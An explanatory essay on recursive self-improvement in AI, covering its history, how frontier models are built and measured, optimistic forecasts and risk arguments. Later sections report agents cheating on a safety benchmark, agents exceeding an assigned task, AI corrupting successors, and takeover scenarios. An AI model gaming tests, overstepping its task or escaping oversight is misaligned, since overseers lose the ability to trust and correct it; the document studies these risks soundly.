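# Recursive self-improvement in AI and the acceleration of beneficial and harmful technology

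## What recursive self-improvement is and how the argument runs

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build still better ones. The idea was mainly theoretical until 2025 and 2026, when the companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") models began to hand large parts of their research to those models. Some researchers now expect the loop to multiply technological capacity in general, speeding up science, medicine and administration as well as cyberattacks and weapons development. Others expect it to run into limits, or to greatly accelerate software development but little else.

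Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. A researcher who asks a chatbot for a few lines of code and pastes them into a program is getting assistance. Under delegation, AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on a computer by themselves) do most of the work, while people set the goals and judge the results. Under full automation, an AI system would design, train and test its own successor with nobody directing it.

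At the end of 2026, the use of AI in AI research lies somewhere between assistance and delegation, depending on the kind of work. Delegation has gone furthest in programming. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by people at universities, research institutes and AI companies. AI does a smaller share of AI research as a whole. The paper cites Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as reporting that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Full automation has not happened. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated in June 2026 that "We are not there yet", and no company has announced full automation since.

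The work still left to people is mostly making decisions. Anthropic gives new employees tasks like repairing a broken export button, gives experienced ones goals like finding out why the network slows down under load, and lets the most senior decide what a team should build next quarter. Its models now handle much of the first two kinds of work. They are weaker at deciding what is worth doing and which results to trust, a form of research judgement that researchers often call "taste".

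### Where the idea comes from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

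The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out the middle step of the argument in *The Singularity*. A machine that is better than people at design can design something better than anything people can build. If people built the machine, it can therefore design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on. Chalmers distinguished this from a "speed explosion", in which the designers become faster without becoming more intelligent. Suppose that two years of design work always double the speed of computers. Once AI systems do the designing, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite speed, but a process can stop well short of infinity and still go far beyond human ability.

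Neither chain of reasoning establishes how large each improvement is. Each machine may improve on the last by a smaller margin, or take more work to build. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some input to the loop runs short.

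Good was both hopeful and worried. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also called it the last invention that people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Later quotations often drop this condition, though Gizmodo printed it.

The term "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively trace it to writings from 2001 and 2008 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons AI might pass the human level very quickly. By December 2008, he held that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" (run away) when turned on itself, and should rarely advance at a human pace. *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*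 summarizes the claim. Progress so far looks like neither outcome, but this hardly tests the claim because people are still involved in the improvement process.

Authors still mean different things by the term. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it whether AI does a little of the work or all of it, and whether progress explodes or fizzles out. Anthropic reserves it for full automation. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, requires a system that also improves its ability to improve. Similarly, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, count a process as recursive only if the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes, itself improves. A laboratory that used one fixed procedure to produce better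 agents every month would meet Ord's definition but not theirs. The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* distinguishes an "easy" kind, where AI systems replace human researchers, from a "hard" kind, where an AI system rewrites itself and keeps its memories and goals.

So the statement "recursive self-improvement has begun" is true in Ord's sense and false in Anthropic's. "Intelligence explosion" also has different meanings. Chan and colleagues use it to mean that AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Ord remarks that perhaps nobody in the field literally expects this.

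### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. To build one, developers first collect and filter data such as text, code and images, and they increasingly use existing models to generate more. Researchers choose the algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts its weights. They test these choices on small models and extrapolate the results to the large one.

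The main training run comes next and can take three months or more. Large numbers of specialised chips adjust the network's weights a little at a time until it predicts its data well. Further training, much of it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, turns this text predictor into a model that can carry out tasks. Testers then measure what the model can do and how it behaves.

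Recursive self-improvement takes compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and carry out experiments. These uses compete for the same chips, so running more AI researchers leaves less compute for their experiments.

An AI system can do much of the work of AI research. It can write the training code, produce and filter data, launch experiments, watch a run for faults, read the results and draft the next test. In principle it can also choose the experiments. But chips still have to do the arithmetic for each training run, and even a clever researcher, human or AI, can only find a method that needs less of it.

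AI systems can improve their successors through software or hardware, and improvement through software is much faster. Software here means data, algorithms, code and the way a laboratory organises its work. When an AI system finds a better training method, its developer can use the improved system in research almost at once. Hardware means chips and data centres. AI can help design a better chip, but manufacturing it and building a data centre to run it takes years. Chan and colleagues therefore concentrate on an intelligence explosion through software alone.

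Ord uses the term "generation time" for how long one trip round the loop takes, and he thinks it has been neglected. If every new generation needs its own three-month training run, the loop can turn at most about four times a year, however good the researchers are. Developers can partly avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much can be gained this way.

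The software loop attracts so much attention because the possible workforce is so large. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached the level of expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single frontier developer's present compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. However, those millions would have to share one stock of compute for their experiments.

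### How researchers measure progress

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues measure it by the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. This measure is narrow because GPT-2 was a small model and some methods save more compute at larger scales.

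Besides efficiency, researchers measure what a model can do, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. Models eventually solve nearly every problem in a benchmark, and it then stops being useful for comparing them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, therefore combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale, so that researchers can compare old and new models even when no single test suits both. ECI points have no natural meaning, so it takes other evidence to tell how useful a ten-point gain is in a laboratory.

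METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is METR's estimate of how long skilled people would need to do it, and most of the tasks are in software. According to Anthropic, the horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The model may finish a 12-hour task much sooner than a person would, but it fails at half the tasks of that length.

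Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI help than without it. A programmer who finishes in one day what would otherwise take four has an uplift of four. The term also covers the help a would-be attacker gets from a chatbot. People are poor judges of their own uplift. When Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to estimate theirs in March 2026, the median answer was about fourfold, but the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Uplift on one task is also an unreliable guide to uplift on a whole project, because the remaining tasks take as long as before.

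### The argument in five premises

Chalmers rewrote Good's paragraph as numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one to reject. The wider argument, from AI that improves AI to faster technology of every kind, allows the same treatment:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. The resulting loop is strong enough to speed AI progress up.
3. The ability that AI systems gain in this way is general, and not confined to AI research.
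4. General ability speeds up other technologies.
5. Those technologies serve good and harmful ends alike.

If all five hold, recursive self-improvement speeds up beneficial and harmful technology together. Chalmers's own version of the argument also requires that no "defeater" (a disaster, a lack of will, or active prevention) intervenes. The same condition applies here, since governments or companies could decide to stop or slow the loop.

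Doubts about whether AI can do AI research concern its judgement more than its skill. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that its models already do this well. The company concedes that today's training methods may never produce a great researcher's judgement. In that case, AI would remain a very powerful tool, and progress would be limited by how fast people could choose the work and check it.

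The premise about the strength of the loop has a modest and an ambitious reading. On the modest reading, AI only makes AI research some number of times faster. On the ambitious reading, the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing hardware and other outside inputs stay fixed. This requires each advance to speed up the next by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop is not yet that strong but is getting stronger. The wider argument needs only the modest reading, though it then predicts a smaller speed-up. If even the modest reading is wrong, AI progress continues at roughly the rate that growing budgets and new chips already produce.

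Getting better at AI research may not make AI equally better at other work, because AI research suits AI unusually well. It happens on computers, and a test often shows within hours whether a change worked. Anthropic expects the skills to transfer to the rest of science. Cunningham and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI systems become superb at narrow optimisation while broader, economically valuable abilities lag behind. Such systems would be excellent at improving AI but not much more useful than before to a hospital or a ministry.

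Chan and colleagues point out that even AI systems with superhuman general ability may not speed technology up much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. Anthropic similarly notes that no amount of intelligence can reveal early what a drug does over decades of use. If general ability does not carry over into faster technology, good designs accumulate while they wait to be tested, manufactured and approved.

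The least disputed premise is probably that these technologies are dual-use, meaning they serve both good and harmful ends. A system that finds a flaw in a program helps both people who want to repair it and people who want to break in. If nearly all the uses were good, or nearly all were harmful, it would be clear whether to welcome faster technology.

The loop would add speed, but AI's generality, its acceleration of technology and its dual use do not depend on it. They already apply to existing models, and Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level.

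Rapid progress makes the order in which technologies arrive important, and the five premises don't specify that order. Even if a dangerous technology and its remedy both arrive ten years early, the dangerous one can do great harm if it comes a year before the remedy. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence could keep pace in largely digital fields such as computer security. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to patients one at a time. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to favour the processes that create risk over those that reduce it, with AI capabilities advancing faster than safety research and society's ability to understand and respond.

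## The view that self-improving AI would bring decades of benefits early

Optimists about recursive self-improvement think technology that would otherwise take a century could arrive in about a decade, early enough to help people alive now. They disagree about how much of this speedup depends on AI improving itself. Some think growth in compute and ordinary efficiency improvements would be enough.

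### A compressed century in biology

The best-known statement of the view comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He assumes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory equipment. Its developer can run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He used the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on AI's risks, and wrote that such systems might be only one or two years away (Fortune, 2026).

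Amodei doesn't expect this population to transform the world in days. He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where extra pilots add little once there are no more planes to fly. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments also slow progress, and physics sets limits that nobody can remove. Amodei expects greater intelligence to make it possible to get around many of these obstacles over time, for instance by replacing a test on live animals with a new test on cells.

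He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a method for editing genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, researchers could pursue many at once. At ten times the rate, 50 to 100 years of progress in biology would take 5 to 10 years.

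This reasoning relies on hindsight, which makes it easy to see that CRISPR could have been noticed earlier. A list of successes leaves out the equally promising leads that failed and the experiments needed to find out which leads would work. Amodei presents the tenfold figure as a guess.

He is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Both views follow from how he thinks about experiments. Each round takes a certain amount of time, however clever the planners are, and some rounds have to follow others, but a huge workforce might run a great many experiments at once.

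Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. He thinks that if AI produced drugs with large effects, a delay of about a year per drug would still allow radical change within a decade. He hopes for reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, cures for most mental illness and a lifespan of 150 years, though he expects to be wrong about the details.

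Recursive self-improvement is only a small part of this argument. Amodei says in a footnote that powerful AI will probably help create still more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than readers might imagine because factors other than intelligence will eventually determine the pace of progress.

### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) make a similar claim about technology in general and quantify it. To illustrate the scale, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would take place in late 1925, and people would walk on the moon in mid-1929.

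Their estimate starts from two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI research effort, which they measure as the number of remote human researchers who could contribute as much, grows about 25-fold a year. The second rate is the product of two trends. Running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and the compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. For example, a million tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-3.5 cost $20 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model could produce as many for about $0.04.

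While people still do most research, this growth hardly shows in the total. Once AI contributes as much as people do, it dominates. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI will probably reach this parity within two decades and could do so well within one. They then consider two scenarios for the ten years that follow:

| | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | No growth | 2-fold a year |
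| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5-fold a year | 5-fold a year |
| Compute for running AI | 2-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year |
| AI research effort | 5-fold a year | 25-fold a year |
| Total over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

Only the aggressive scenario includes self-sustaining acceleration, to which they give roughly even odds. Their conclusion needs only the conservative one.

To turn research effort into technology, they use an equation from growth economics:

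g = α × S^0.75 / A^2.4

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace. Dividing by A^2.4 makes each advance harder than the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse take both exponents from an earlier economics paper by Bloom and colleagues, who assumed the 0.75 and estimated the 2.4 from data for 1930 to 2015. Research effort grew by about 4% a year over that period, which in the equation yields technological growth of 1.25% a year.

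To make a century of progress in a decade, technology must advance ten times as fast. Research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. It must then grow by about 40% a year, or 29-fold over the decade, to keep up with the rising difficulty. The total increase is about 620-fold. Since effort would not jump overnight, MacAskill and Moorhouse put the requirement at about one doubling a year, or a thousandfold over the decade. Research effort grows far more than that even in the conservative scenario, which they calculate would produce over three hundred years of progress.

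The calculation so far treats research as if it consisted only of thinking. To allow for laboratories, equipment and manual work, they give thinking a weight of 0.7, roughly labour's share of research spending, and physical inputs 0.3. If physical inputs don't grow at all, the first jump has to be nearly four times as large and later growth about 43% faster. They therefore raise the required increase to ten-thousandfold, which is still only a thousandth of the increase in the conservative scenario.

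The conclusion holds even if these numbers change a lot. If researchers duplicate one another's work so much that the exponent is 0.25 instead of 0.75, the same arithmetic requires a roughly 300,000-fold rise, before any allowance for physical inputs. Ten million is still more than enough.

A different form of equation, given in a footnote to the paper, lowers the estimate further. In this version, a growing workforce uses up the tasks it can do in parallel and then has to wait for experiments that must be done one after another. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then speeds technology up only about thirteenfold, even though this version leaves out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. The paper concedes that "the case no longer seems clear". The estimate therefore depends less on how many AI researchers there will be than on whether extra thinking can make up for the wait for experiments.

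This view also depends on AI actually matching human researchers. The 25-fold growth rate mostly reflects copies becoming cheaper and more numerous. Twenty-five times as many copies do 25 times as much research only if the model can do every part of the work, and until then people have to do the rest.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI expect from the loop

The companies' own accounts give AI research a more central place. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe three possible futures. In the slowest, AI capabilities level off, perhaps because more compute and data do not produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Existing models still spread through the economy, and a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000. Favaro and Clark think this future is unlikely because no capability Anthropic can measure has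 levelled off yet.

They think the world is probably heading for a future in which AI does most of AI development while people choose the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. They expect this to revolutionise office work and government services, but warn that it could be used for mass surveillance and manipulation. In their fastest scenario, AI systems design their own successors, and the pace depends only on the supply of compute and how quickly the systems find more efficient methods.

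In this last future, Favaro and Clark expect skill at AI research to transfer to the rest of science. They don't argue for this at length, but their view that AI still lacks research judgement suggests a reason. Chemists need that judgement too, so a system that acquired it through AI research might be able to use it in chemistry. The inference is weaker for fields where experiments are slow and few, because a system that learned from thousands of quick tests has had little practice at working with only a few.

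OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives several reasons for building an automated AI researcher. The system could make advanced AI cheaper, so that people worldwide can benefit. It could also work on defences against dangerous AI and on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do the right thing by human standards. In a June 2026 plan, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki went further, saying they will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment.

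Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind* that defence is the strongest reason to continue training much smarter models quickly. He wants them to secure infrastructure, stop rogue AI agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He also has a competitive reason, since he believes OpenAI can stay at the frontier only by working towards recursive self-improvement. He says the company could make its models better at mathematical research, but it gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research. Mathematics is therefore a lower priority for now, though it might benefit from self-improvement.

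The defence argument is persuasive mainly if other developers will press ahead anyway. If they all slowed down together, there would be fewer dangerous systems to defend against. Pachocki accepts much of this and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He doubts that any company can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. OpenAI likewise says its reasons for automating research do not show that it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

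### From more research to more benefit

More research effort brings more technology only if researchers keep finding good ideas. Evans (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, cites an estimate that research productivity halved about every 13 years until language models recently raised it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation allows for ideas becoming harder to find. It does not explicitly include another effect Evans describes, in which each big breakthrough in AI draws researchers to it and leaves their successors with a narrower range of ideas to combine. Evans writes about human researchers, but a million copies of one model might produce an even narrower range of ideas.

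*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that it would be surprising if hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers made almost no difference, and that their work could outweigh the growing difficulty of research. This applies only to the thinking involved in research, because artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to design better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. They also point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine made no progress. That may make the estimate defensible, but the view loses much of its appeal if the progress doesn't include cures for diseases such as cancer. The case for early cures still depends on Amodei's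 separate argument about biology.

Their estimate also assumes that people adopt new technology much faster, because it measures technology by productivity, which rises only when people put inventions to use. For the estimate to hold, hospitals, factories and ministries would have to absorb a century of changes in ten years. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a largely sympathetic reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that human imperfections, institutions and laws will slow progress more than Amodei expects. Amodei himself says that regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. He thinks medicine is different, because people generally use new drugs once they exist.

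The companies make similar concessions. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicts faster progress in drug development and materials science, but also that daily life will "still feel surprisingly constant" because the way people live has so much inertia. Inside Anthropic, people cannot review code as fast as AI now writes it, an example of Amdahl's law.

AI researchers as a group have been less confident that the speed-up would come quickly. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about the argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent thought it about as likely as not that the argument was broadly correct. The median respondent also gave explosive progress a 20% chance of happening within two years of human-level AI and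 an 80% chance within thirty. These answers had hardly changed since 2016, but respondents gave them before AI was doing most of the programming at the leading companies.

The companies that make this case also profit from it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Altman as calling science, and the institutions that distribute its benefits, the most important way that life improves. A company can raise $1.4 trillion more easily for a machine that will transform science than for a better programming tool. In 2024, Amodei wrote that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they talk about AI's benefits, and gave this as one reason Anthropic had said little about them. The Decoder, a news site, found OpenAI's proposal for a way to slow AI development somewhat awkward given the company's plan to automate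 AI research.

The companies' financial interest is a reason to look for outside support for their argument, though it does not make the argument wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who published their paper through the research organisation Forethought, provide some support. They are less optimistic than the companies about the consequences, and most of their paper concerns the dangers of having to deal with a century of new technology in ten years.

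## The view that the same speed-up would outrun society's defences

Some people who expect large benefits from faster AI research also expect serious danger from it. Jakub Pachocki, who wants OpenAI to train smarter models quickly so that they can help with defence, is a co-author of the paper by Chan and colleagues. So are Jack Clark of Anthropic and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Chan and colleagues accept that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. They also warn that it could cause AI capabilities to outgrow society's capacity to adapt, lead people to lose oversight and control of AI systems, and erode checks on power.

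Slower progress could also help terrorists, put unreliable AI systems in important positions or make one government much stronger than its rivals. The case against a rapid speed-up therefore depends on what danger the speed itself adds.

### Less time to adapt

An intelligence explosion would bring forward biological attacks, cyberattacks and disruption of the labour market. People would have less time to avoid dangers, such as by agreeing not to develop a technology, and less time to prepare for those they cannot avoid. Chan and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI progress becomes ten times as fast as today, so that a year's worth takes about five weeks. A law that took two years to draft and pass would then come into force after twenty years' worth of progress at today's rate.

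This would matter much less if defences sped up by the same factor. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the problem as a difference between two quantities:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and stop those systems. The gap between them, G, widens whenever C_AI grows faster than C_control. Neither quantity has an agreed unit. A widening gap does not prove that a catastrophe is coming, because existing safeguards may be strong enough to handle more capable systems, and a constant gap may already be unsafe. The argument therefore needs evidence about which safeguards would fail, and at what level of capability, as well as evidence that AI progress is speeding up.

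Defences that need physical work, such as vaccines, are the most likely to fall behind. Even in computer security, where Chan and colleagues think defence could keep pace, human procedures inside organisations may slow defenders down. Developers could also build a model skilled in biology before they have good safeguards against its misuse.

Rapid change can also do harm without an attack. Cunningham and colleagues think the cost of moving workers into new jobs may rise with the speed of the change, as some economists believe happened when Chinese imports displaced American manufacturing. Governments in a hurry may also make worse decisions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns of restrictions on AI that are too broad or unenforceable.

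Governments also have to plan without knowing whether the speed-up will happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an extreme challenge, since experts disagree about whether decades of progress could happen in years.

### Weaker oversight of AI research

As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the expertise to recognise them. Automation would have these effects even if research stayed slow. Faster research also means there is more work to check in less time.

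*Measuring AI R&D Automation* uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap in some ways. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them constantly, which human employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer write code could spend the time on checking, though they might instead use it to make models more capable. Faster progress tends to widen the gap, because each week produces more code, experiments and decisions to review, and each decision matters more if the next model could be a much larger advance.

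Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists large jumps between models as one danger. When progress is gradual, a moderately powerful model with a fault does moderate harm, and developers can learn from it before they build a stronger one. If they skip the intermediate models, the first clear example of the fault may come from a system that can do severe damage. Long training runs could make the jumps larger. If research becomes much faster but each run still takes three months, progress will arrive in a few big steps.

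Ord also warns that a single unaligned AI system, one with goals its developers did not intend, could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it. Chan and colleagues share this worry. If a faulty model chose the training data for its successor, the fault may persist in the successor even after the company withdraws the original. When self-improvement is fast, several generations could pass before anyone noticed.

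The paper also warns that AI systems could operate outside their developers' computers and form networks that are hard to contain. As an illustration, it cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents acted well outside an assigned task. The worst outcomes it considers, the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, would require far more capable systems than the ones in that incident. The incident shows that containment can fail, but it is weak evidence of how likely those outcomes are.

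### Weaker checks on power

Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. Faster progress could upset this balance by turning the same lead in time into a bigger lead in capability. If progress were ten times as fast, a company three months behind its rival would be behind by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Ord expects these wider gaps to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

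Chan and colleagues apply this to states. A modest lead in military research could become a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack before anyone had gained a decisive lead. Inside a country, a small group with secret access to the best systems could use them to influence key decision-makers. In the longer run, automating the state's work would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. This could also happen slowly, but legislatures and courts would then have more opportunity to respond.

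The paper concedes that the spread of technology could preserve the balance. It cites a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is fairly small at today's pace, but if progress were ten times faster, a four-month gap would equal more than three years of progress at the current rate.

The spread of technology also depends on companies releasing what they build. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half of the 20 expected companies to keep these models to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason given for secrecy was competitive advantage, while those who expected release mostly cited the companies' need for money.

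Wider access to AI makes it harder for one government or company to dominate, but it also gives dangerous abilities to more people. Anyone who relies on wider access to protect the balance of power needs a separate way to deal with misuse.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he wrote that rapid acceleration could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He added that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

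In November, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that matter, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He called this risk "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the true risk is lower because governments may slow development down.

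He gave shorter-term figures in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), where he spoke as a private citizen. He put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. He thinks laboratories protect their models and methods too poorly to stop safely in the middle of an intelligence explosion, because a company that paused over a dangerous-looking system would risk someone stealing it and carrying on. He therefore wants companies to pause work on better algorithms before that point.

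Bengio warned the UN Security Council in a speech on 23 September about catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He also rejected AI companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, which he said was the product of their own choices. He wrote in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that the companies had given safety research a lower priority while moving relentlessly towards recursive self-improvement. He doubts that governments will regulate in time, and he urged employees who put safety first to leave.

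This contradicts an important part of Pachocki's case for speed, which is most persuasive if other developers will continue regardless. Bengio replies that the companies can slow down, but he also told the Security Council not to rely on them to do so. If one company slows down, the others can still continue, so Bengio's position depends on an agreement that does not yet exist.

Christiano's percentages are personal judgements, not the output of a published model. Bengio has an institutional interest because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and his appeal to employees is also a recruitment letter for it. Neither fact makes the warnings wrong. Other researchers describe the situation less dramatically. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says that people have for years used models to help build the next generation,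 and that past attempts to have models train better ones brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

The 25 interviews show that researchers can worry about recursive self-improvement without being convinced that it will lead to explosive growth. In 18 of them, researchers said automated AI research would amplify other AI risks, and in 17 they feared that society would adapt too slowly. Researchers raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews, so at least nine must have expressed both these doubts and the fear of amplified risks. The interviews took place in 2025, when AI did less of the research than it does now.

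### Whether safety research would speed up as well

The argument would be much weaker if AI researchers made systems safer as quickly as they made them more capable. Some safety research seems easy to automate. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in small language models, including deception and a tendency to agree with users' mistakes. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and testing them on benchmarks. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen.

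The experimenters also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven faults for which people submitted one. However, the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the runs, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so a company could afford a great deal of this work.

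All ten faults had benchmarks before the agents started. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important safety questions don't have them. Developers can find out whether a new method makes a model more capable by training the model and testing it. They can't test the safety of a very powerful system by putting it where it could do serious harm, so they have to study weaker systems and indirect signs, then judge what the results mean for the powerful one.

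Using AI systems as researchers could make this judgement less reliable. Training on human approval rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes, in which case a thousand agreeing studies provide much less evidence than they appear to. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers could become confident that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI tries to deceive them.

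Capability research needs judgement too, so AI's weakness there should slow both kinds of work. But a failed attempt to make a model more capable wastes compute and can be followed by another try, while a failed judgement about safety may put a dangerous system into use. Trial and error can therefore replace much of the missing judgement in capability research, but not in the part of safety research that matters most. This is a good reason to expect safety research to fall behind in a fast self-improvement loop, though nobody has measured by how much.

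### What could give society more time

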